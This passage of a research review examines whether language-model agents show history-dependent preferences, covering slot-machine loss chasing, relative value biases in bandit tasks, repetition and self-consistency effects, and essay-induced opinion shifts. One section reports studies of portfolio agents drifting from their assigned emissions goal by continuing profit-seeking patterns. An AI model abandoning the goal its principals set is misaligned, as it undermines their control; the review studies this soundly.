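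But a model may have treated the earlier peak as evidence about the share's future price. A share that has traded at $400 before may seem more likely to reach $400 again. In the team's larger market simulation, the share's underlying value followed a random path with no trend, but the team did not give the model this information. Telling the model the odds of each future price would separate a belief that the price will recover from a preference for getting back to the peak.

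*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents (2026)* examines whether trading agents keep their style after losses. It compares 16 agents with a strong tendency towards loss aversion with 16 that have a weak one, and reports behaviour consistent with loss aversion in all four models tested, though less so in DeepSeek. But losses also leave an agent with less money, and the agent may learn from them how well its style works, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the past.

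### Do gambling agents chase their losses?

Loss chasing means taking larger risks after a loss, often to win the money back. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. When they could choose their bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win.

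These figures exaggerate how much the models increased their bets. A player who bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has gone from betting 30% of the balance to 43%, which counts as a 43% increase although the bet is the same. The averages also count every decrease as zero, so even random changes in bet size produce an average increase. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and interpret their measure as exposure to risk after a loss, not simply as larger bets.

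They also varied how much freedom Llama 3.1 8B had to choose its bets:

| Betting rule | Went bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.60 |
| Model chooses each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 |
| Model chooses each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 |

Bankruptcy rose sharply when the model could change its bet each round, although its average bet was smaller. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to choose again after a loss. But the rules also change which options are available after a loss. With a fixed bet of $70, a player who loses once has $30 left and must either stop or bet all of it. A player who can choose each bet could continue by betting $5. The model might therefore continue more often because it has better options, rather than because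 it lost.

The models' beliefs about the game also seem to matter. The basic prompt did not give the odds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes described a run of losses as a possible "cold streak". In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told models that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately would maximise expected value. When the models could choose their bets, this information reduced the bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% for Llama, from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to 0% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama's remaining bankruptcies are harder to attribute to ignorance of the odds, but the model may not have used the information properly.

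The slot machine had no fixed last round, so differences in the time remaining are not a major concern, but differences in wealth are, because a player has less money after a loss than after a win. In a separate analysis of two models' internal activations, the researchers removed the effects of balance and round number from their measure of loss chasing. In the slot-machine game, the activations still predicted 6% of the remaining variation for Gemma and 11% for Llama. The models' responses to losses therefore varied in ways that balance and round number did not explain, but the analysis covered only rounds after losses, so it could not compare them with rounds after wins.

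Some of the models' explanations suggest that they used the starting balance as a reference point. In a related investment game, GPT-4o-mini had $70 left and mentioned "the need to recover from the previous loss" before setting a target of $100. The prompt included an instruction to set a target, so the model might not have chosen that goal otherwise. In a matched-state test, researchers could give two players $70 and the same stated odds, but tell one that it had started with $100 and the other with $50. If the first player took more risks, the difference would more likely be due to the starting balance than to current wealth.

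### Do models copy human patterns or value outcomes this way?

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models copy human behaviour. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment in which people had been either loss-averse or unusually willing to risk losses, and offered the models coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In a second experiment, the models first read the abstract of a real paper that reported either strong or very weak loss aversion in people. The table shows the average λ for each model.

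| What the model read first | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people were loss-averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 people were loss-averse | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people were willing to risk losses | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Paper reporting strong loss aversion | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Paper reporting very weak loss aversion | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The models became more loss-averse after reading about loss-averse people, even though a group of 43 is much weaker evidence than one of more than 10,000. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) also rose, to 1.52, when it read the full paper on strong loss aversion instead of the abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy human behaviour superficially, even when the text calls it a bias.

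Without a paper to read, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09, which the researchers interpret as very slight loss aversion. But their method gives almost the same number to an agent with no loss aversion. They divide the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model refuses and by the largest loss it accepts, then average the two results. An agent that maximises expected value and declines even bets will accept a $5 loss and refuse a $6 one, so its λ is (6/6 + 6/5) / 2, or 1.1. If it accepts even bets, its λ is about 0.93, close to Qwen's λ after it read about people willing to risk losses.

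The experiments show that text in a prompt can change how a model treats losses. They are weaker evidence that text in the training data produced the model's usual behaviour. The prompts with scientific papers also told the models to answer using only the information provided, which a model could take as an instruction to behave like the people in the study. The invented experiment is more convincing because its published description contains no such instruction.

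Lee and colleagues also tested copying by adding an example game to the prompt. Across three commercial models, with fixed or variable bets, an example of a player raising bets clearly increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. In that case, Gemini with variable bets, the bankruptcy rate was 52%, compared with 21% after a cautious example. An error in the examples made raising bets look somewhat more profitable, which may explain part of the difference. The test provides little evidence about habits learned in training, because it varied only the prompt.

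The models in these studies generally neither asked more for a mug than they would pay for one nor gave losses about twice the weight of gains. We would expect both if they were reproducing the best-known human results. They could still be copying something else in their training data, such as advice about fair prices or expected value. But copying could then explain almost any result, unless researchers measured what the training data contained and used that to predict the models' choices.

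Some evidence also suggests that models copy human preferences less when doing so costs more. In another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, people reportedly preferred one of two currencies with equal value. When following this preference cost nothing, 37.5% of the models' responses followed it. When it cost half the expected winnings, 17% did. A preference that models actually hold can also weaken when following it costs more, so this result doesn't show whether the models were copying people or valuing the currency themselves.

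The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn from human writing to judge a sale by the purchase price and then do so consistently. As with the unfinished project, an experimenter could look for a stable gap between two cutoffs, here the lowest guaranteed prices at which investors who paid $300 and $400 would sell. If the investor who paid $400 consistently required a higher price, the experimenter could add a report of people doing the opposite. If the gap then disappeared or reversed, as the reports of loss aversion would lead us to expect, the model would have no stable preference about the purchase price, even if its earlier choices had looked consistent.

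## Does an option's value depend on what it was once compared with?

An investor's reference point may be the price they paid for a share. For other choices, it may be whatever else was available when the agent first learned about an option. An agent with relative valuation judges an option partly by how it compared with those alternatives, even when they are no longer available. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* describes an example in honeybees. Bees that had learned to expect a 50% sugar solution were more likely to leave a 20% solution than bees that had only known the 20% solution.

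### Learning in pairs, then choosing across them

Researchers usually test for relative valuation in two phases. In the learning phase, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines that always appear in the same pairs, and sees what each machine paid. In the transfer phase, it chooses between machines from different pairs and gets no feedback.

Suppose machine A pays 60 and always appears beside a machine that pays 70, while machine B pays 50 and always appears beside one that pays 40. An agent that later has to choose between A and B earns more by choosing A, but people often favour the machine that was the better of its pair. A model of human learning in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* subtracts the pair's average value from each machine's value. A is then worth 60 − 65 = −5 and B is worth 50 − 45 = 5, so an agent that learns this way chooses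 B and earns 10 less on every play.

In the human studies behind this model, people learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to seek gains. This was puzzling because the best possible result in a loss-avoidance task is zero. Zero looks good, however, when the agent compares it with the loss it could have had.

### The bias in language models

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, adapted a version of this test used with people. They used eight slot machines with average payoffs from $15 to $36, in steps of $3, and paired the two lowest-paying machines, then the next two, and so on. Each pair appeared five times, and the prompt listed all the earlier payoffs from both machines. The model then chose one machine from each of the 28 possible pairs. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times per model.

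Only two of the four models learned well enough for further analysis. By the last round of learning, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine of a pair about 99% of the time and Llama 2 70B 82% of the time. The most informative transfer choices were between a machine that had been the better of its pair and a higher-paying machine that had been the worse of its pair. The table shows how often the models chose the higher-paying machine in two of these comparisons.

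| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $21 over $18 | GPT-4 Turbo, $33 over $18 | Llama 2, $21 over $18 | Llama 2, $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Rate feelings about each machine first | 30% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Estimate each machine's payoff first | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
| Record states the difference between payoffs | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Record lists each payoff separately | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |

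With the standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the $18 machine over the $21 one, but rarely over the $33 one. Llama 2 showed only weak signs of the bias. The size of the bias depended heavily on how the prompt presented the payoffs. Stating how many dollars more one machine had paid than the other strongly increased the bias in both models, though it added no new information. Listing each payoff on its own line nearly removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo but made little difference to Llama 2.

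*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025), first released as *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), reports a larger study by the same researchers. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on five bandit tasks, each with four to ten machines and 48 to 60 learning rounds. The table gives averages over all tasks and models.

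| | Neutral record | Record with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the learning phase | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct choices in the transfer phase | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Transfer choices of the machine with higher relative value | 69.8% | 82.9% |
| Tasks with a clear relative value bias | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The comparisons made it easier for the models to learn which machine in a pair was better, but harder for them to choose well between machines from different pairs. In the task with payoffs from $15 to $36, an agent that always maximised its payoff would choose the machine with higher relative value 62.5% of the time. The models chose it 72.1% of the time with the neutral record and 92.6% of the time with the comparisons.

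GPT-4 Turbo made the most correct transfer choices, 84.7%, but also had the strongest bias. This is possible because relative and absolute value conflict in only a minority of those choices. In an extra test with just two pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 one only once in 57 runs, so the bias doesn't seem to come from having too many machines to track.

Another task separated how often a machine outpaid its partner from how much it paid on average. One machine always paid $26, and its partner paid $27 four times in five and $12 otherwise. The partner usually paid more, but its average was $24. Like people, the models tended to prefer machines that usually outpaid their partners.

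### How much weight does the old comparison get?

To estimate the weight of these comparisons, Hayes and colleagues fitted simple learning models to the choices. In these models, the value of a payoff is

v = (1 − ω) × a + ω × r

Here a is the payoff's position in the range of all payoffs so far, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. r is its position among the payoffs in the same round. With two machines, r is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower. The weight ω is 0 for an agent that ignores comparisons and 1 for an agent that uses only comparisons.

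In the earlier example, payoffs range from 40 to 70, so

v(A) = (1 − ω) × 2/3  and  v(B) = (1 − ω) × 1/3 + ω

B has the higher value when ω is above 0.25. The fitted ω averaged 0.11 with the neutral record and 0.26 with the comparisons. An agent with an ω of 0.11 would choose A, while one with an ω of 0.26 would only slightly prefer B.

Learning models that included relative value usually gave the best account of the choices in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. The machines in this task paid one point or nothing. One pair won 10% and 40% of the time, and the other won 60% and 90% of the time. An agent that already favours the 40% machine over its partner may give extra weight to that machine's wins, and it may likewise give extra weight to the losses of the 60% machine. The average fitted learning rates were about 0.49 for results that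 confirmed a belief and 0.16 for results that contradicted it. With these rates, the estimates for the 40% and 60% machines settle around

(0.4 × 0.49) / (0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.16) ≈ 0.67

and

(0.6 × 0.16) / (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.49) ≈ 0.33

The agent now rates the worse machine higher, although it never values a payoff by comparison. This explanation doesn't fit the task with $18 and $21 machines well. Each machine's payoffs stay within a dollar or two of its average, so giving some of them extra weight can't easily close the $3 gap between the machines.

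The researchers also tested Gemma 7B, a model with no training for chat or instructions. In the $15 to $36 task, it chose the machine with higher relative value 61% of the time with the neutral record, no more often than a payoff maximiser would, and 91% of the time with the comparisons. They then checked which of the 3,072 units in its final layer tracked the difference in value between the two machines on offer. With the neutral record, 19% of units tracked absolute value and 3% tracked relative value. With the comparisons, the figures were 2% and 72%. These results suggest that pretraining on text is enough to produce relative valuation, though they don't prove that the model used those units to choose.

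### Do reasoning models have the same bias?

There seems to be no published two-phase test of reasoning models, so it is unclear whether they share the bias. The models in these studies are from 2023 and early 2024, and under the standard prompts they had to answer without explaining. Since the bias almost disappeared when models estimated the payoffs first, a model that makes these estimates without being asked might not show the bias.

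*Mind the (DH) Gap!* provides the closest recent evidence. When the prompt listed past payoffs instead of stating the odds, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still chose much as a payoff maximiser would, while Gemini 2.5 Pro moved somewhat further from payoff maximisation. However, the options had not previously been compared with others, so the experiment tested whether models could use a list of payoffs, but not whether an old comparison would bias their choices.

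Reasoning may not help with every bias. Kraishan tested four model families on 30 scenarios about other biases, and the reasoning models were no less biased than matched non-reasoning models in any family. But relative valuation may be easier to correct, because a model can avoid it by averaging the payoffs in the prompt.

### Why this comes close to history dependence

In the transfer phase, the offer is the same regardless of which machines the two were paired with earlier. If the experimenter defines the state as the two machines on offer and the past payoffs of each, the earlier pairings are part of the history but not the state. The agent's money and holdings are also the same after either history, whereas an investor who bought at a lower price would have more money or different holdings.

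A strict matched-state test would keep the payoffs of A and B the same and swap the options they were paired with. Hayes and colleagues instead compared the models with an ideal agent. One of their tasks came close to such a test, because it had three machines that each paid $50 on average. Two were the best in their groups, while the third appeared beside a machine that paid $86. A consistent preference for the first two over the third would directly show the effect of the earlier comparison, but the researchers' published breakdown of choices by pair leaves out this task.

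A machine's old partner could also affect the agent's beliefs. If the agent assumes that paired machines are similar, A should look even better because its partner pays 70, which is the opposite of the bias. But the agent might instead assume that something about each pairing raises or lowers both payoffs, as an easy exam raises everyone's marks. A's 60 might then be a poor result when payoffs were high, and B's 50 a good result when they were low, so choosing B would make sense. The prompts make this assumption less likely by saying that some machines pay more than others on average. GPT-4 Turbo also chose correctly after estimating the payoffs, which suggests that it did not make this assumption.

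### Is it memory, compression or habit?

A person might choose B because they have forgotten how much A paid. The language models had every payoff in the prompt, so they didn't need to remember any, although they could still have used the record badly. Faulty memory doesn't seem to explain the effect in starlings either. According to *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, starlings preferred one of two options with equal delays because of the context in which they had learned about it, even though their behaviour showed that they still expected the correct delays.

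An agent might also reduce the record to something simpler, such as which machine won. *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options* reports that bees remember only an option's rank when they compare options from different settings. An agent like this would choose the $18 machine over the $33 one as readily as over the $21 one. GPT-4 Turbo did not, so it must have kept some information about amounts. Llama 2 came close to choosing by rank alone when the record included comparisons. Compression could explain why those comparisons matter so much, because they give the model a ready-made summary of which machine won.

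Habit is another possible explanation. People choose the better machine of each pair more often during learning, and they may keep choosing it out of habit. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) suggests including such repetition when fitting models to choices. But in their first study, Hayes and colleagues did not show the language models their own earlier choices, so the models could not have copied them.

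If GPT-4 Turbo preferred machines that used to win, the extra payoff needed to make it switch should be fairly stable across prompts. With the standard prompt, it stopped favouring the $18 machine when the other paid somewhere between $3 and $9 more. This cutoff rose to between $9 and $15 when the record stated the payoff differences, and fell below $3 when the model estimated the payoffs first. The prompt also told the model to maximise its total payoff, so choosing the $18 machine went against its instructions. A poor summary of the payoffs therefore explains the results better than a preference about the past.

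### Why comparison can help an agent learn

Relative valuation may have benefits that outweigh these mistakes. *Humans and Rats* (2026), from INCIA, a neuroscience institute in Bordeaux, summarises a study that found relative valuation in both species. According to the summary, adjusting values to their context makes processing varied environments more efficient but distorts some choices.

Comparison can also encourage exploration. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, trained simple reinforcement-learning agents to find food in a grid. The agents learned from the reward

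f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the task's own reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of its action's value, and ρ is a fixed target, which the researchers call an aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much the agent learns from the plain reward, from its expectations and from comparison with the target. The researchers searched for the weights and target that led agents to collect the most food.

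In a small grid where the food stayed in place, agents that learned only from how the reward compared with a target collected an average of 2,097 units of reward in 2,500 steps, while those that learned only from the plain reward collected 1,322. With a target of 0.9, an agent that learns from comparison gets −0.9 from an empty square. The empty squares it has visited soon have lower values than unvisited ones, which are still at zero, so it keeps trying new places. An agent that learns from the plain reward gets zero from every empty square and has to find the food mostly by chance.

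The advantage was larger when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the averages were 840 for the plain reward, 2,669 for comparison, and 2,846 for comparison and expectation together. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step learns to value the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Subtracting a target of 0.95 leaves only 0.05 per step, so the agent values the square at 5 and gives up on it much sooner after the food has gone.

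Comparison can also harm performance. In a larger grid that returned agents to the start whenever they found food, some agents began to avoid it because repeated visits had given the starting squares very low values. Adding the expectation term prevented this, and lowering the target by 10% halfway through also improved performance.

The expectation term is the only one of these added terms that makes the reward depend on history, because Q reflects the agent's experience. When it is the only term added, food worth 1 gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that expected 0.8, but a reward of 1 to an agent that expected nothing. Subtracting a fixed target affects only how the agent learns. All runs in a given environment have the same number of steps, so the subtraction lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

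Dubey and colleagues built comparison into their agents' rewards, but the language models showed relative valuation even though their task had no such reward. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this tendency could come from the models' architecture or from patterns in human writing.

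## Do a language model's own earlier choices change its later ones?

Unlike the models in Hayes and colleagues' first study, most agents can see what they have already done. A coding agent reads its previous commands before it writes the next one, and a chatbot's first answer stays in the conversation. That answer could affect the next one because the model values consistency, which would be a preference about the past. It could also have an effect without such a preference, because the model treats its answer as evidence or because language models tend to continue the patterns in their text.

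### Valuing consistency or repeating out of habit

Suppose a player chooses A or B in each of two rounds. A is worth 6 points in the first round and 5 in the second, while B is worth 5 and then 7. The best plan is A followed by B, for 13 points.

Now suppose the player values consistency, and repeating its first move is worth 3 extra points. Playing B twice is then worth 15, playing A twice 14, and A followed by B still 13. This player starts with B, giving up a point now so that it can be consistent later. A player with a habit of repeating itself starts with A, intending to switch, and then tends to play A again because it doesn't plan around the habit.

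If both players start with A, their second moves can look identical. The first move distinguishes the players better, because neither has an earlier move to repeat and only the player who values consistency has a reason to prepare for the next round.

### How the Preference-Behavior Model handles repetition

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) treats repetition as a habit. Its Preference-Behavior Model jointly estimates what a language model values and how its choices depart from those values.

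They fitted it to three games in which a language model plays with a scripted partner for one to five rounds. Both players receive 10 tokens per round and choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The prompt includes the partner's rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

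The utility of a game's outcome is

U = [θₘ((1 − θₐ)X + θₐY) − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E] / 10

X is the model's total money, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. θₘ, θ_eq and θ_env are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. The formula has no term that rewards the model for acting as it did before.

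Each action a gets a value q(a), the utility the player expects to gain from taking it. The player may discount later gains by a factor δ, or plan only one step ahead, which it does with probability ω. The probability of an action under either kind of planning is

p(a) = exp[β q(a) + b R(a)] / Σₐ′ exp[β q(a′) + b R(a′)]

R(a) is 1 if a is the action the player took in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The precision β controls how closely choices follow the values. The repetition bias b is positive for a player that tends to repeat itself and negative for one that tends to switch. Finally, the player lapses with probability ε and picks one of the 11 actions at random:

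P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) p_full(a) + ω p_one(a)] + ε/11

The bias b therefore changes the current choice but not the value of any outcome, and the player doesn't anticipate it when planning. With two actions and no lapses, the odds of repeating the last action are exp[β(q_repeat − q_switch) + b].

In the A-and-B example, with β = 1 and each point worth one unit of utility, a habitual player with b = 3 who has just chosen A repeats it with odds of exp(−2 + 3), or 73% of the time. A player with no habit but a 3-point taste for consistency repeats A equally often. The two players differ in the first round, when the habitual player chooses A 73% of the time and the other chooses it 27% of the time.

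Raising the precision, β, would also distinguish the two players. If β doubled and nothing else changed, the player who values consistency would repeat A 88% of the time, and the habitual player 27%. Higher precision strengthens the effect of everything the player values, including consistency, but doesn't change b.

Repetition alone is weak evidence of a habit in these games. If the partner always does the same thing, the same action may be best in every round. Some partners copy the language model's previous move, which gives the language model another reason to consider that move. The choice model accounts for both through q, so b should measure only the repetition that the values don't explain. But b will also reflect errors in the utility formula. If the formula omits a preference that favours the same action each round, the fit could attribute the resulting repetition to habit. Abels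 and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and behaviour together does not separate them uniquely.

### What the fitted model can predict

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 500 scenarios per game. They ran each one without special instructions and with 24 personas that described what the model should value.

They repeatedly fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and tested its predictions of choices in the rest. The full model predicted better than a planner that acted perfectly on the persona's instructed preferences. It also predicted better than two partial versions, so fitting the preferences and fitting the behavioural terms both helped. One version kept the instructed preferences and fitted only the behavioural terms, and the other fitted the preferences but assumed almost perfect choices.

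They then moved the fitted model from one game to another without adjusting it. It usually predicted the language model's action at least as accurately as the planner that was given the instructed preferences. The exceptions were that it was modestly less accurate for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. Models fitted to the collective-risk game transferred best. The transferred model also gave higher probabilities than the planner to the actions the language models took, but the planner was easy to beat on this measure because it gave almost no probability to any action except the one it ranked highest.

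These results don't show that the language models had a habit of repeating themselves. Abels and colleagues don't report the fitted b for any model or game, so we don't know its size or even its direction. They also don't compare the full model with one that lacks only the repetition term. The transfers included b along with every other parameter, so the other parameters alone could explain a successful transfer.

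A repetition bias might help explain another finding. In one-off choices, all three language models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. A model fitted to the one-off choices underestimated how much money they would keep for themselves, even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In games with several rounds, the final choice may partly repeat earlier ones, and the one-off fit has no term for this. But repetition is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the weight on the partner's money stayed near zero even when the game fits included the repetition term b.

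The term also counts only identical contributions as repetition, so a player that contributes 4 tokens and then 5 has not repeated itself, although it may be staying close to its last choice. To isolate the effect of the player's earlier action, a matched-state test could change only the previous contribution in the record and use a partner that doesn't react.

### Hiding a model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) edited the record in a similar way in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. They then asked again, either leaving the model's first answer in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt either included advice from a fictional language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, or had the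 advice blanked out.

The table shows how often the model changed its answer. The figure of about 12% follows from the other rates and the average.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Against the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blanked out | About 12% | 0% |
| For the first answer | Near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Seeing its answer also made the model more confident in it. When the researchers hid the answer and blanked out the advice, the model's average confidence in its first choice barely changed between the two occasions, but it rose by 21 percentage points when they showed the answer.

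The answer gave the model almost no new evidence. If the model assigns b a 75% chance of being right, seeing that it answered b adds no information about the city. Yet the effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size, even though that answer could be more informative, because the other model might have different information. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This differs from Xiao and Yu's search tasks, where crediting earlier work to someone else made no detectable difference.

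Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. To rule out the possibility that it was simply copying its earlier answer, they asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it must have processed the question again.

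That rules out copying without reading, but not a repetition bias like b. Suppose seeing an answer adds 3 to its log-odds. If the model would otherwise choose the opposite answer 60% of the time, it will now keep the visible one 93% of the time. If it would otherwise choose the opposite answer 99.9% of the time, it will keep the visible one only about 2% of the time. So with the same bias, the model could correct most errors on easy questions or leave most of them in place, depending only on how strongly it would otherwise favour the right answer. The bias could also apply only to text that the model recognises as its own, which would explain why crediting the answer to another model removed the effect.

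Sticking to an answer can even offset another error. The model gave too much weight to opposing advice. With its answer hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, it should still be 56% sure:

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

It should therefore keep its answer. Gemma usually switched at this level of advice unless it had started out about 96% sure. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 30 points too low when its earlier answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was shown, so seeing its answer brought its confidence closer to the correct value.

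This is good evidence that a model's own answer can affect its next one without adding information. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the effect too. But the model never had to give anything up to stay consistent, so a preference for consistency and a bias towards its own text could each explain the result equally well.

### Writing an essay, then giving an opinion

Writing an essay for one side of an issue can shift people's opinions towards that side, especially if they feel they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution. It was then told to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales.

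The larger of two studies had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had enough of the other. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, and higher numbers are more favourable.

| Essay | No choice | Nominally free choice |
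|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative groups was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one. Most of the shift therefore didn't depend on having a choice. GPT-4o could already have produced the arguments on either side, so writing the essay gave it little new evidence. Favourable text tends to make further favourable text more likely, and Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result.

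Lehr and colleagues argue that the text in the context window can't explain why choice made the gap wider, and that GPT-4o has some functional counterpart to a human sense of self. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that this text isn't a rival explanation, because any effect of a prompt on a language model works through it, including any effect of the words "freely choose". In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics the human effect, and they offer new data in support.

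Cummins and colleagues are right that sensitivity to choice doesn't require a self. The two prompts differed in wording as well as in whether they offered a choice, and GPT-4o wrote new essays in each condition. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. But four ratings can't measure everything in an essay that might influence a later answer. A closer comparison would put the same essay in both conversations and change only the request before it. Another version could credit the essay to someone else, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers.

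Even a clear effect of choice would be hard to interpret as a preference over histories. GPT-4o was only giving an opinion. It didn't have to choose between outcomes or give anything up to keep its opinion consistent with the essay. The simplest explanation for the shift that occurred without a choice is that the model continued the tone of the text. The extra shift when it had a choice might reflect a pattern learned from human writing, in which people defend what they chose to say.

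### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Over a long task, an agent's record may contain dozens of its own actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether such a record can lead an agent to depart from its assigned goal. They put language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. In the most relevant setting, the prompt told the agent to minimise carbon emissions in the long run, but first to maximise profits until the fund met a target. The agent then had to notice that the fund had met the target, sell its high-emission shares and buy cleaner ones.

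The researchers measured drift by comparing each agent with a version that had pursued low emissions from the start. If that version put 80% of its budget into clean shares and the tested agent put in 60%, the score for drift through action was 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measured how many high-emission shares the agent failed to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action (buying the wrong new shares) in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction (failing to sell the old ones), even after 64 steps of profit-seeking, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. All the agents drifted more after longer periods of profit-seeking, and they drifted through inaction more often than through action.

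The old shares are part of the present state, so keeping them doesn't by itself show that the agent cares about its past. The agent also had to use a tool to find out whether it had met the target, so some of the drift could come from not noticing that the phase had changed. GPT-4o mini often named the wrong goal when the researchers asked it at the end, at least in runs where it also received messages urging it towards profit.

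To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main reason. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies.

This supports the idea that the agents continued the pattern of their own messages, since they could hardly have preferred random strings. But an agent that answers with more nonsense fails to buy any clean shares, which raises its drift score without showing that it has adopted a different goal. The agents that drifted most in this test also tended to drift most in the original one, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

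The tendency to repeat can also help an agent keep pursuing its goal. When the goal stayed the same and the prompt stated it forcefully, agents drifted little despite messages urging them to change. They could succeed by repeating their earlier actions, whereas the change of phase required them to stop repeating them.

In a final experiment, Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continued from each other's profit-seeking records. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's record than after its own. Sonnet drifted through action after GPT-4o mini's record, which it had never done after its own. Sonnet had not made the choices in that record, so this result is evidence against a model's tendency to stick with its own choices being the main cause of drift. However, most of the differences were not statistically significant, and large gaps between the two models remained. Another possible explanation for the differences,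 which the researchers set out to test, is that Sonnet's record contained more useful information, such as reminders of the long-term goal.

All four models in the study date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare later models because Sonnet's scores were already so low. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), examines how pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

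An experimenter could run a matched-state test by giving two copies of the agent the same shares and telling both that they have met the target and should now minimise emissions. Only one copy would have a record of buying for profit. If both sold the high-emission shares, the agent probably drifted earlier because it failed to notice the change. If the copy with the record kept them, the experimenter could remove the details of its past trades, leaving a sentence saying that it had made them. The copy should then sell if it was only repeating a pattern, but might still keep the shares if it prefers to stand by past decisions.

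## Do agents' choices form a consistent ranking around closed loops?

A loop test checks whether an agent's choices fit a single ranking of the states it moves between. It doesn't vary the agent's past, whereas the portfolio test would compare two copies of an agent with the same shares and different records. Failing a loop test doesn't show that an agent cares how it reached a state, because even an agent with no memory can rank states inconsistently. An agent can also pass when its choices depend heavily on its past.

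### Paying to go round in a circle

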